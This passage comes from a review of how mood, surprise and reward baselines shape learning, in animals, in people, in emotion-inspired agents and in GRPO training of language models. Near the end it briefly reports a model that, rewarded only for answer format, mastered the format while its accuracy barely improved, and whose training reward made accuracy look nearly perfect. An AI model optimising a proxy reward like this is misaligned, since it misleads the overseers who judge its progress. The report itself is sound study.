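In *Serotonin Neurons Modulate Learning Rate through Uncertainty* (2022), Grossman, Bari and Cohen tested their model of serotonin in mice that chose between two spouts, each of which gave water with a probability that changed without warning. The mice learned faster when recent outcomes suggested that the probabilities had changed. The activity of many serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, the brainstem nucleus that supplies much of the forebrain's serotonin, tracked the uncertainty that the model calculated. When the experimenters temporarily inhibited these neurons, the mice still learned but adjusted their learning rate less well. Removing this adjustment from the model changed its behaviour in a similar way.

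This is close to the specific loss that a removal test should produce, and it resembles the effect of basolateral amygdala lesions in rats. In *An Effect of Serotonergic Stimulation on Learning Rates for Rewards Apparent after Long Intertrial Intervals*, Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) had instead stimulated serotonin neurons in mice. The stimulation increased the learning rate, but the effect showed only in choices made after a long pause. After short pauses, the mice seemed to repeat what had just worked, a simpler strategy that the stimulation did not alter.

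The same recordings can also support another interpretation. Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Prospective Code for Value in the Serotonin System* that serotonin neurons represent expected reward, with an emphasis on increases in it. Their account covers many responses that other researchers had attributed to reward, surprise or uncertainty. If it is right, serotonin may influence the learning rate without directly signalling uncertainty. The inhibition experiment is stronger evidence for the effect on learning than for any one account of what the neurons encode.

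### Judging an ambiguous cue

Researchers often study mood in animals by testing how the animals respond to a cue that could mean something good or bad. Harding, Paul and Mendl (2004), in *Cognitive Bias and Affective State*, trained rats to press a lever for food after one tone and to refrain after another, because pressing after that one brought unpleasant noise. Some rats lived in stable housing, while others faced unpredictable disruptions such as damp bedding or a tilted cage. When the experimenters played tones between those two, the rats from unpredictable housing pressed less often and more slowly after tones close to the food tone, as if they expected food less.

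*Unexpected Rewards Induce Dopamine-Dependent Positive Emotion-Like State Changes in Bumblebees* (Perry, Baciadonna and Chittka, 2016) describes a similar test in insects. Bees flew to an ambiguous target sooner after an unexpected drop of sugar water, and a drug that blocks dopamine receptors removed the effect. The surprise influenced how the bees responded to something unrelated, as mood does in people.

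Across studies, the effect is real but usually small. *Optimism, Pessimism and Judgement Bias in Animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 measurements from 71 studies of 22 species and found that animals in better conditions responded more optimistically on average. The difference was larger when the analysis left out the familiar training cues, as expected if the treatment mainly affects how animals interpret ambiguity. Results also varied with the type of task, the rewards and punishments in training, and the animals' sex. *Pharmacological Manipulations of Judgement Bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that drugs with known effects on human mood generally shifted animals' judgements in the expected direction, but the effect depended on the drug, the dose and the cue.

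A pessimistic response can have more than one cause. Suppose a rat values food at 1 and noise at −1, and an ambiguous tone leaves it 60 per cent confident that pressing a lever will bring food rather than noise. Pressing is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the rat presses. If stress lowers its confidence to 45 per cent, pressing is worth −0.1. If its confidence stays at 60 per cent but stress lowers the value of food to 0.6, pressing is worth 0.36 − 0.4 = −0.04. Either change stops the rat from pressing, but only the first changes how it interprets the tone. A rat might also press less because it is tired. Tasks that require an active response to both cues can rule out simple inactivity, but separating expectation from value requires further tests that vary the size of the reward.

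### Several roles in one chemical

Lesions and drugs can show that an animal needs a chemical for some behaviour, but not which of the chemical's roles the behaviour depended on. A rat that stops responding to a cue after losing dopamine may have stopped learning about the cue, or may still know what it means but no longer act on it. Steinberg and colleagues also point out that drugs alter neurons for too long to isolate a particular burst of firing.

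Even a brief dopamine burst may influence behaviour directly as well as through learning. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, reanalysed recordings from mice that had already learned that an odour predicted water. On trials with a larger dopamine response to the odour, the mice licked more before the water came. Between trials, with no cue present, licking also rose in the quarter of a second after a spontaneous dopamine peak, though not in every phase of the experiment. Hennig and colleagues conclude that dopamine has both effects. But when Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at the cue in trained mice, licking on that trial stayed at 2.3 licks a second.

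Training an animal without dopamine and testing it after dopamine is restored can separate dopamine's role in learning from its role in acting on what was learned. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning about Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) used mice with a genetic mutation that prevented their dopamine neurons from making dopamine. Caffeine made the mice active enough to train in a maze. When L-DOPA later restored their dopamine, the mice showed that they had learned where the food was. Dopamine was therefore not essential for this learning, although other evidence shows that it can drive or change learning. But these mice had lacked dopamine since before birth, so other systems may have taken over part of its role.

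Experimenters can also underestimate what a signal contributes if they remove it but leave other systems intact. Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025), in *Opponent Control of Reinforcement by Striatal Dopamine and Serotonin*, found that rewards raised dopamine and lowered serotonin in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Dampening either response alone impaired learning only slightly, but dampening both disrupted it severely.

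## Experiments on mood, surprise and arousal in people

In a typical experiment on mood, people gamble for small sums and report every few trials how happy they are. Chance decides the outcomes of the gambles, so these experiments manipulate luck. Researchers usually measure brain activity, pupil size and temperament without manipulating them, so their conclusions about those are based on correlations.

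### Happiness and earnings

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 and 150 choices between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants moved a cursor to show how happy they were at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. No prize was above £3, yet successive ratings typically differed by 17 points. By the end, participants had £28.51 on average but were no happier than at the start. The equation that best explained their ratings was:

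Happiness(t) = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub> Σ γ<sup>t−j</sup> CR<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> Σ γ<sup>t−j</sup> EV<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>3</sub> Σ γ<sup>t−j</sup> RPE<sub>j</sub>

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if they chose that instead, and RPE is the gamble's result minus EV. Here γ is a forgetting factor, not the discount on later rewards. It averaged 0.61, so a win five trials ago had 8 per cent of the effect of a win on the current trial.

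All three weights were positive, and prediction errors counted for more than expectations. Suppose each expected pound adds 4 points of happiness and each pound of prediction error adds 8. A gamble that pays £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1. Winning adds 4 + 8 = 12 points, while getting nothing lowers happiness by 4 points (4 − 8 = −4). If the gamble is instead between nothing and a loss of £2, getting nothing adds −4 + 8 = 4 points.

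On average, the equation explained 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings. Total earnings explained only 8 per cent of the change in happiness from start to finish, which could easily be chance in a group of 26. People might have lost track of their earnings, so Rutledge and colleagues repeated the task with 22 people and kept the total on the screen. Earnings now explained 19 per cent of the change. After the researchers used the last ten trials to predict the final rating, earnings explained 9 per cent of the remaining variation. This was not statistically significant, but a sample of 22 is too small to rule out a modest effect of wealth.

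In another version, 21 people saw the results of only half their gambles. Choosing a gamble with a good expected value made them happier even when they never learned the result, as if the offer itself were a pleasant surprise. When they did learn the result, a larger reward raised happiness and a larger expectation lowered it, as expected if happiness depends on prediction errors. But an equation that used the gamble's reward instead of the prediction error fit nearly as well, explaining 39 per cent of the variation in the median participant's happiness, compared with 43 per cent for the equation that used the error.

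Participants in small laboratory studies may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Rutledge and colleagues therefore put a 30-choice version of the task in a phone game, which 18,420 anonymous, unpaid people played for points. They divided the players into 92 groups of about 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expectations in 91 of them.

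Later studies have found similar results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted the equation, with an added term for gradual drift in mood, to one laboratory sample, two online samples and one clinical sample. On average, the equation explained 47 to 69 per cent of the variation in mood, and prediction errors again outweighed expectations. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, published in August 2026, tested 163 healthy volunteers on a lottery task, a general-knowledge quiz and a puzzle task, then repeated the tasks two weeks later. Sums of past feedback, in which older feedback counted for less, described mood well in all three tasks. Baseline mood and sensitivity to feedback were also reasonably stable across the two sessions.

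The role of dopamine is less clear. Rutledge and colleagues scanned their first group and found that activity in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, predicted the next happiness rating. But they found no statistical evidence that outcomes affected happiness through this activity. They also cite an experiment in which L-DOPA did not improve the mood of healthy volunteers. Happiness and dopamine may therefore respond to similar quantities without one causing the other.

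### Surprise about winning and surprise about the amount

Participants in the gambling task had nothing to learn, because the odds were always even. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. In a stable version, one car had an 80 per cent chance of winning each race. In a volatile version, the better car changed every 20 races. Before each race, the screen showed how many points a winning bet on each car would earn. These amounts varied at random, so they gave no clue to which car was more likely to win.

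Someone who thinks a car has a chance p of winning can make two kinds of error, where the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

probability error = outcome − p

reward error = points × (outcome − p)

If p, the estimated probability of winning, is 0.8, a win produces a probability error of 0.2 however many points it is worth. The reward error is 2 points for a win of 10 points and 10 points for a win of 50. Only the probability error helps a person decide which car is better.

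The participants considered points when they chose, and often bet on the less likely car if it offered enough of them. But points mattered much less to their happiness. Probability errors explained 50 per cent of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 44 per cent in the volatile one, compared with 38 and 39 per cent for reward errors. Adding the estimated chance of winning to probability errors raised the variation explained to 58 per cent in the stable version and 62 per cent in the volatile one.

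Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on learning more than on reward. But a model that used only a fading count of wins and losses, without probabilities, explained 57 and 63 per cent of the variation in happiness. The model with probabilities did better in the stable version of the task and about equally well in the volatile one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the size of a win mattered little than that happiness tracks a quantity used in learning. People also saw the points on offer before each race, so the size of the prize was never itself a surprise.

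People's average learning rate was 0.16 in the stable version of the experiment and 0.47 in the volatile one, so they relied on fewer past races when the odds kept changing. The forgetting factor for happiness hardly differed, at 0.59 and 0.63. To resemble human mood, a learning agent's running account of how things are going probably needs a timescale separate from its learning rate.

### The weight of early events

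In all these equations, recent events matter most. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* compared this standard "recency" model with a "primacy" model, in which a person's expectation is the average of all previous outcomes and mood depends on a sum of those expectations, with older ones given less weight. The first outcome still counts most in that sum because it is included in every expectation, whereas the latest is included in only one. After four outcomes, with a forgetting factor of 0.6, their weights are 0.85, 0.63, 0.45 and 0.25, from first to last.

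The researchers used three versions of the gambling task. Prediction errors came at random in the first, in good and bad blocks in the second, and in blocks adjusted to each person's mood in the third. Each model predicted every mood rating from the ratings before it, and the table gives the median squared error of those predictions.

| Group and task | Primacy model | Recency model | Difference |
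|---|---|---|---|
| 60 adults, random | 0.0165 | 0.0171 | 4% |
| 89 adults, fixed blocks | 0.0088 | 0.0097 | 9% |
| 80 adults, adjusted blocks | 0.0137 | 0.0160 | 14% |
| 72 adolescents, adjusted blocks | 0.0066 | 0.0077 | 14% |
| Depressed adolescents only, adjusted blocks | 0.0043 | 0.0072 | 40% |

The primacy model did better in every group, but its advantage in the first two tasks was small and only just significant in one-sided tests. Mood also fell steadily during the random task. None of the recency models in the results table had a separate drift term, and the primacy model's slowly changing average may have captured part of the decline. The ten models in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* included drift but no primacy model, so that study can't show whether the primacy model would still do better against recency models with drift.

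Even in the primacy model, recent outcomes affect mood through the prediction error. The researchers therefore conclude only that early events matter more through expectations, not that they matter more overall. The task took no more than 40 minutes, so "early" means the start of a session.

### Which record of reward fits best

Of the four theories of mood as a running record, the one based on average prediction error fits these results best. If happiness followed average reward alone, a higher expectation would not make the same outcome feel worse. The primacy result suggests that something like average reward also affects happiness.

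Integrated advantage, a record of how good a person's choices have been, explains the results of the original gambling task less easily. The odds were known and even, so winning a gamble showed only that the person had been lucky, yet their happiness still rose. Rutledge and colleagues also found that adding the options people had turned down did not improve the equation enough to justify the extra complexity. However, the theory allows for the possibility that people use a prediction error as a rough estimate of how good their choice was. These experiments were not designed to distinguish advantage from prediction error by telling people what an unchosen option would have paid.

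The racing-car results fit poorly with all four theories, because in each one the record is measured in units of reward. A version of the prediction-error theory based on surprise at winning, regardless of the amount won, would fit better.

### How a large win changes later rewards

Eldar and Niv's wheel-of-fortune experiment tested the reverse effect, that of mood on learning. Of the 56 participants, 30 did only the behavioural task and 26 did it in a brain scanner. They played two sets of slot machines that paid 25 cents at a time, and between the sets they won or lost $7 by chance. On a scale from −5 to 5, mood rose by 0.38 among the winners and fell by 0.97 among the losers. By the third game, the difference in mood between the groups was no longer significant.

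Participants also completed a questionnaire about hypomanic traits, which are associated with unstable mood. Only high scorers later preferred the machines they had played in the better mood. This difference between high and low scorers appeared in both groups, though with a p-value of 0.05 each time. The draw did not change people's estimates of how often each machine paid, so it seems to have changed how much they valued a reward. In the scanner, the striatum's response to rewards changed in the same direction.

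The outcome of the draw was random, so its effect is causal. The evidence for the role of mood instability is correlational. The strength of the bias, estimated from each person's choices, had a correlation of 0.30 with the questionnaire score. The draw also changed more than mood, and Eldar and Niv acknowledge that a large surprise could affect mood and the perceived value of rewards separately. In that case, blocking the change in mood would not remove the bias.

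Two later studies found no effect on learning itself. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, a wheel-of-fortune draw changed people's mood but not how well they learned which shapes were more likely to give a reward. Mood could still bias how large rewards seem. If a good mood makes every reward in a block seem 20 per cent larger, the best option in that block still seems best, so the bias shows only when people compare options they learned about in different moods.

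A drug can apparently make the bias stronger. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood*, each participant won between £7 and £9 in one draw and lost a similar amount in another, on the first and seventh days. SSRIs, common antidepressants that act on serotonin, caused good mood to affect learning. *Misperceiving Momentum*, a brain-imaging study of bipolar disorder, also cites earlier evidence that mood can bias how people value possible gains and losses when deciding.

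Mood ratings alone are a poor way to measure how mood biases perceived feedback. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* reports simulations with a realistic amount of noise in the ratings. The estimated bias correlated at less than 0.40 with the value used to generate the data. Experiments that also measure later choices, as Eldar and Niv's did, are therefore more informative.

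Links between everyday mood and learning have been weaker and less consistent. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, people seemed to learn more from losses when stressed and less when happy, but only in one of two tasks. In *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, people with less stable moods chose more randomly, which resembles a lower inverse temperature, but showed no clear difference in their sensitivity to losses. Neither study manipulated mood, so other differences between people or between days could explain the results.

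### Learning signals and mood over a week

In *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations*, Eldar, Roth and colleagues (2018) followed ten people for a week. The participants reported their mood four times a day and did a learning task on their phones twice a day, while wearable sensors recorded their heart rate and brain activity (EEG). Each person completed 2,316 trials, choosing between images that had different chances of earning a coin.

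Two learning processes explained participants' choices better than one. Expectations learned by the fast process were gone by the end of the day, while those learned by the slow process lasted and even grew about 5 per cent stronger each day without new rewards. When a computer program could decode the fast process's prediction errors more accurately from a session's EEG, participants' mood was better four hours later. More accurate decoding of the slow process's errors predicted better mood 24 hours later.

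| EEG signal | Effect on mood after 4 hours | Effect on mood after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast process | 0.025 | 0.018 (not significant) |
| Slow process | −0.004 (not significant) | 0.053 |

The figures are regression coefficients that control for current mood. The pattern across both delays was significant, but at four hours the fast signal was not a significantly better predictor than the slow one. Neither heart-rate signals nor a choice-based measure of how much people valued rewards predicted either change in mood.

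Mood was predicted by how clearly the brain registered prediction errors, whether good or bad, so the study tests something different from the happiness equation. It is also correlational, and better sleep or closer attention might both sharpen the EEG signal and improve mood later. The link between two speeds of learning and two speeds of mood change is promising, but the study had only ten participants, and a larger one is needed.

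### Pupil size and the learning rate

Pupils widen with arousal, and researchers use pupil size as an indirect sign of activity in the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. In a 2012 study, Matthew Nassar and colleagues measured the pupils of 30 people as they tried to predict the next number in a series. The numbers varied around an average that occasionally jumped. Someone who predicted 100, saw 130 and then predicted 115 had a learning rate of 0.5 on that trial, because the prediction moved half of the way towards the number they saw.

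A nearly ideal learner in this task sets its learning rate α by

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

where Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped, and τ is the share of the learner's uncertainty that comes from not knowing the average. If τ is 0.2 and the latest number fits the old pattern, so that Ω is near 0, the learning rate should be 0.2. If the number is so far off that Ω is 0.8, it should be 0.84.

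People's pupils reflected both quantities. They widened more after a number that suggested a jump, and their mean size was larger while people were still uncertain about the new average. However, pupil size predicted the learning rate on a single trial very weakly, with a correlation of 0.07. A model that also allowed for differences between people reached 0.38.

Nassar and colleagues then manipulated arousal in a second group, with 22 people in the final analysis, by occasionally changing the sound at the start of a trial. They told participants to ignore the change, but it made their pupils wider. It also led people to learn more from the next number if their pupils had been small beforehand, and slightly less if they had been large, though the decrease could have been chance. Because the sound carried no information about the numbers, this is causal evidence that arousal can affect learning.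 The results also agree with the old idea that moderate arousal is best. However, an unexpected sound may affect attention in other ways, and the researchers did not measure noradrenaline directly.

More arousal does not always go with faster learning. Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, had about 60 people reproduce colours from memory and predict the next ones. In one condition, a surprising colour usually meant a lasting change in the colours, so it made sense to learn from it. In the other, it was a one-off "oddball" that was best ignored. Participants knew which condition they were in.

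Surprising colours widened the pupils in both conditions. Larger pupil responses were associated with more learning after lasting changes and less learning after oddballs, as Li and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration. An early component of the EEG response to surprise showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues propose that arousal signals that the current situation is no longer the one the person had in mind, which lets the person attribute the surprise to the right situation, whether or not that situation will last.

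This experiment manipulated the kind of surprise but measured arousal without manipulating it. Even so, its results make it unlikely that the counterpart of arousal is a simple learning-rate signal. An agent that learns faster after every large error, as the Pearce-Hall rule requires, would wrongly learn faster after an oddball.

### Anxiety and changing odds

Browning, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments*, studied how people learn to avoid electric shocks. They analysed data from 30 people whose scores varied on a questionnaire about trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious. On each trial, participants chose one of two shapes, each marked with the strength of the shock it might deliver. In a stable block, one shape led to a shock 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. In a volatile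 block, the chances were 80 and 20 per cent and swapped between the shapes every 20 trials.

People learned faster in the volatile block, as an ideal learner would. The least anxious participants adjusted their learning rates about as much as the ideal learner, and more anxious participants adjusted them less. The correlation between anxiety and the size of this adjustment was −0.42. With only 30 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to −0.68, so the true relationship could be strong or close to zero.

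Anxious participants learned no faster or slower overall than others. They also slowed down as much as others on the choice after a surprising outcome, so they had evidently noticed the surprise. But volatility (how often the odds changed) had less effect on how much they learned, and their pupils also responded less to it. Rats with lesions of the basolateral amygdala show a similar impairment. The evidence in people is only correlational, because Browning and colleagues manipulated volatility but not anxiety.

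In Blain and Rutledge's racing task, participants with more depressive symptoms were less happy in the volatile version (a correlation of −0.23), but not in the stable one. Their symptoms were not significantly related to how well they chose or how much they adjusted their learning rates, so unstable odds can apparently lower a person's mood without impairing their learning.

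## Artificial agents with affect-like mechanisms added or removed

An experimenter can delete one term from a learning program and leave everything else unchanged, whereas a lesion or a drug often disturbs several functions of an animal's brain at once. Researchers have been building emotions into learning agents since the 1990s, but clean comparisons of this kind are rarer than one might expect, and some of the most informative come from engineers who were not thinking about emotion.

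### Early emotional agents

The designs that Moerland and colleagues reviewed derive emotion from four kinds of source. Some use the agent's bodily needs, such as energy or an undamaged body. Some use appraisals, which are judgements about what an event means for the agent's goals, such as how new the event is or how much control the agent has. Others use the agent's own rewards, values or prediction errors. In the rest, the designer connects a sensor directly to an emotion, so that a collision, for example, produces frustration.

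In an agent with bodily needs, the reward is often how much closer an action brings the agent to its ideal condition. If its energy is 5 units too low, a meal that restores 2 gives a reward of 2. If its energy is already ideal, the same meal gives no reward. But a full agent will keep heading for food, much as the overtrained rats kept pressing their lever, unless its energy level is part of the state it learns about.

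Designers let a simulated emotion change the agent's reward, state, choice of action or a setting such as the learning rate. Doya's mapping of brain chemicals to learning settings inspired two conflicting designs from 2012. Shi and colleagues connected the learning rate to fear. Von Haugwitz and colleagues set it to 1 minus surprise, so a surprise of 0.8 gives a learning rate of 0.2. In the Pearce-Hall model of animal learning, surprise instead raises the learning rate.

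Many of these projects reported that emotional agents earned more reward, learned faster or had fewer collisions, but the comparisons were often weak. Moerland and colleagues found no test scenario that a second team had reused, and many papers left out details needed to repeat the work. Most of the simulated worlds were small, and the researchers had usually designed them for their own agent. In two projects based on appraisals, only the emotional agent received an estimate of its distance to the goal, so its advantage may have come from this information rather than from the appraisals.

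### Searching for a useful reward

If an agent does better after a designer adds fear to it, that doesn't show that a learning agent would have developed anything like fear without the designer. In 2010, Singh and colleagues instead separated the score a designer uses to judge an agent, such as the food it eats in a lifetime, from the reward the agent learns from. A program can then try many learning rewards and keep the one whose agents score highest. The best learning reward often differs from the score itself, because food is rare at first and gives a new agent little to learn from. Singh and colleagues found that agents with extra intrinsic rewards did better at the task than agents without them.

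Sequeira and colleagues applied the same idea to emotion. In 2011 they searched for the best weights on four appraisals. Novelty was high in states the agent had seldom visited, and control was high in states it had visited often, so the weights on these two influenced whether the agent explored or stayed with what it knew. Relevance was 1/(1 + distance to the goal), and valence compared the current reward with the value the agent expected. In 2014, instead of supplying the appraisals, they evolved signals with genetic programming, which combines and mutates formulas over many generations and keeps the successful ones. The evolved signals, which they examined only afterwards, resembled emotional appraisals.

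This is better evidence that such signals are useful than the success of a hand-designed emotion. However, genetic programming can only combine the components it is given, and if those include a count of past visits, a formula for novelty is very simple to find.

Moerland and colleagues also describe a 2015 navigation robot by Williams and colleagues (not the Williams who wrote *Do bots feel bad?*). Its designers trained two internal nodes to adjust the settings of its route planner. One node became active when the robot was making progress and had control, and made it drive faster. The other became active with pain and novelty, and made it drive slower. The designers then named the nodes "happy" and "fear". A good test of the name "fear" would be to remove that node and see whether the robot became careless only in painful or unfamiliar places.

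### Rewards relative to expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the search method to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Their agents were Q-learners that looked for food in a grid of small rooms, and each learned from a mixture of three rewards:

learning reward = w<sub>1</sub>r + w<sub>2</sub>(r − Q) + w<sub>3</sub>(r − ρ)

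Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the value the agent expected from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level the designer chooses. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, together with many aspiration levels, and scored every agent by its task reward alone. The table gives the average lifetime score of the best agent of each type.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
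|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random place after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, random place after each meal | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Aspirations helped the agents explore. Suppose four rooms lie in a row, the last contains food worth 1, and the aspiration is 0.95. An empty room earns −0.95, so its value falls below zero, while untried rooms keep their starting value of 0. The agent therefore moves on to new rooms until it finds the food, which earns 0.05, and stays there. An agent with only the task reward values every empty room at 0 and wanders at random. High starting values have a similar effect, but Dubey and colleagues found that this effect could not fully account for the benefit of aspirations.

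Expectations and aspirations also helped when the food moved. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a room where the agent can eat at every step approaches 100 under the task reward. With an aspiration of 0.95, it approaches 5, and adding an expectation lowers that to 1.04. If the food then disappears and the agent stays in the room, the value of 100 takes about 690 steps to halve at a learning rate of 0.1. At the same rate, the value of 5 reaches zero in about 51 steps, and the value of 1.04 reaches zero in 7.

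Part of the effect of expectations has a simple explanation. If one collects the terms in Q, the update becomes ordinary Q-learning with a rescaled reward and different settings:

new learning rate = α(1 + w<sub>2</sub>)

new discount factor = γ / (1 + w<sub>2</sub>)

In the larger grid, the best agent with both an expectation and an aspiration had a w<sub>2</sub> of 0.6. This raises the learning rate by 60 per cent and lowers a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.62, so the agent learns faster and gives much less weight to later rewards. Dubey and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every type of agent but kept the discount factor fixed. An agent without expectations might have gained some of the same benefit from a lower discount factor.

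Aspirations stopped helping when the options were nearly alike. In a task with ten slot machines whose average payouts lay close together, an agent with a fixed aspiration scored 4,786, and one with only the task reward scored 4,792. The agent with the aspiration was also less satisfied, if one treats the learning reward as satisfaction, as Dubey and colleagues do for the sake of argument. When the machines differed more, a fixed aspiration raised the score from 4,384 to 4,649, and an aspiration that rose in steps raised it to 4,796. A standard method that gives uncertain options a bonus scored 4,876, so aspirations made up for a crude method of exploration but did not match a better one.

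When the payouts drifted constantly, a fixed aspiration lowered the score from 32,220 to 30,880, while an aspiration that rose by 5 every 1,000 steps increased it to 34,609, although scores varied widely between runs. Over time, the agent with the rising aspiration earned more but fell further short of its aspiration.

In a simplified version of the larger grid, an agent with a fixed aspiration began to avoid food. Each meal sent it back to the start, where many small disappointments had given the rooms very low values. When it stood one step from the food, it took a three-step detour. This happened because learning had lowered the values of some rooms before others. The aspiration had not changed the best policy, since subtracting a constant from every reward does not change how policies rank in a task without an end. Reducing the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life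 raised the average score from 132 to 145.

### Subtracting the average reward

An agent can subtract its own running average of past rewards instead of a constant chosen by a designer. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested this in continuing tasks, which have no natural end. Suppose an agent moves in a circle through states A, B and C, and earns 3 each time it leaves A and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After the agent subtracts its average reward of 1, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Only the differences between the values help the agent choose, and when all the values are near 100, an error of only 2 per cent in a neural network's estimates would obscure those differences.

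In one test, an agent decided which jobs to admit to a group of servers. The values it learned without centring were around 268 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,434 at 0.999, compared with about 0.4 and 0.5 with centring. As the discount factor approached 1, performance deteriorated only without centring. Naik and colleagues also added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The ordinary agent's learning varied greatly with the constant, while the centred agent's barely changed. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centring increased the rate of reward by 10.76 per cent on average in simulated robot tasks.

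In a small problem where the only task was to predict rewards, an agent without centring took longer to learn, but its error eventually fell as low as that of an agent that knew the exact average reward from the start.

Centring could also make it easier for an agent to change how patient it is. Raising the discount factor shifts every value by a large constant, which an ordinary agent has to relearn state by state. A centred agent can recalculate the constant at once. Naik and colleagues suggest that future agents might discount later rewards heavily after the world has changed, then become more patient once the world is predictable again.

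In a task that ends, the same subtraction can remove the agent's reason to reach the goal. Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 for every step until it gets out. A route of 5 steps gives a total of −5 and a route of 20 steps gives −20, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Centring subtracts the average reward of −1 per step, so every step gives 0, all routes are equally good and the agent has no reason to leave. As in Niv and colleagues' model of vigour, the subtraction affects choices because the total amount subtracted depends on what the agent does.

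### Replacing the learned baseline in language models

Language-model training used to rely on a second network, the critic, to estimate a value after each piece of text. The critic takes up memory and can be unstable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces it with the average grade of several answers to the same question. As *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains, this descends from an older method that subtracted a running average of rewards, but GRPO also divides the result by the spread of the grades:

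advantage = (grade − group average) / standard deviation of the group's grades

Right answers are graded 1 and wrong ones 0. If one of eight answers is right, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

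According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO removes the critic but keeps the rules for updating the policy, and it replaces the critic's estimates for individual steps with one number per answer. If a proof goes wrong only in its last line, GRPO discourages the correct lines as strongly as the faulty one.

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, measured what this costs outside language. They trained agents on five control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated body walk, with ten runs for each version. The versions without a critic used no baseline, a random number, a running average, a batch average or GRPO's scaled group average. Most of their results were too close together to tell apart. The agent with a critic did much better in every task except pole balancing, which is short.

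Much of the critic's benefit in these tasks probably came from credit assignment, since replacing one simple baseline with another made little difference. But the comparison didn't fully isolate the critic's effect, because the agent with a critic also discounted later rewards and updated its policy after shorter stretches of experience. In one running task, none of the other versions learned anything until de Oliveira and colleagues gave them a discount factor below 1.

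In language models, removing the group average seems to matter little, at least in short runs. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. With standard GRPO, the model answered 52.6 per cent correctly after 80 training steps. Four variants averaged between 49.7 and 53.7 per cent, including one that dropped the group average and reinforced only above-average answers. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so Hou could not establish much of a ranking. A modest loss of speed or stability could easily go undetected with only two 80-step runs per variant.

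Changing the reward had a much larger effect. In another set of runs, Hou rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format. By the end, 97 per cent of its answers had that format, but its accuracy had improved only 16 to 30 per cent as much as it did when Hou rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy appeared nearly perfect when Hou first measured progress with the training reward instead of checking the answers separately.

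Random mistakes in the grades were far less harmful. When Hou reversed 10 per cent of the grades, two runs kept 91 and 106 per cent of the improvement. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the goal is the same but the gap has narrowed from 1 to 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fully cancel this narrowing, although Hou argues that it does. If half the answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without the mistakes, so the gap after division still falls from 2 to 1.6. The optimiser, which adjusts the size of each update to the size of recent ones, could compensate for the remaining difference.

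These results fit the prediction that a baseline affects the speed and stability of learning but not the goal. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much each question counts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows how this can amplify noise. Suppose several answers are equally good, and a noisy grader gives half of them 0.51 and half 0.49. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 turns these meaningless differences into advantages of 1 and −1, as large as those between right and wrong answers. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the grades were noisy. It made little difference when the grades were rare but reliable.

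### When curiosity becomes the goal

Training on reward can leave a model with little variety in its choices. In Hou's standard run, a measure of the variety in the model's next piece of text fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 within 120 steps, without any increase in inverse temperature. Designers use curiosity bonuses to keep agents exploring, but these bonuses can compete with the task they are meant to help.

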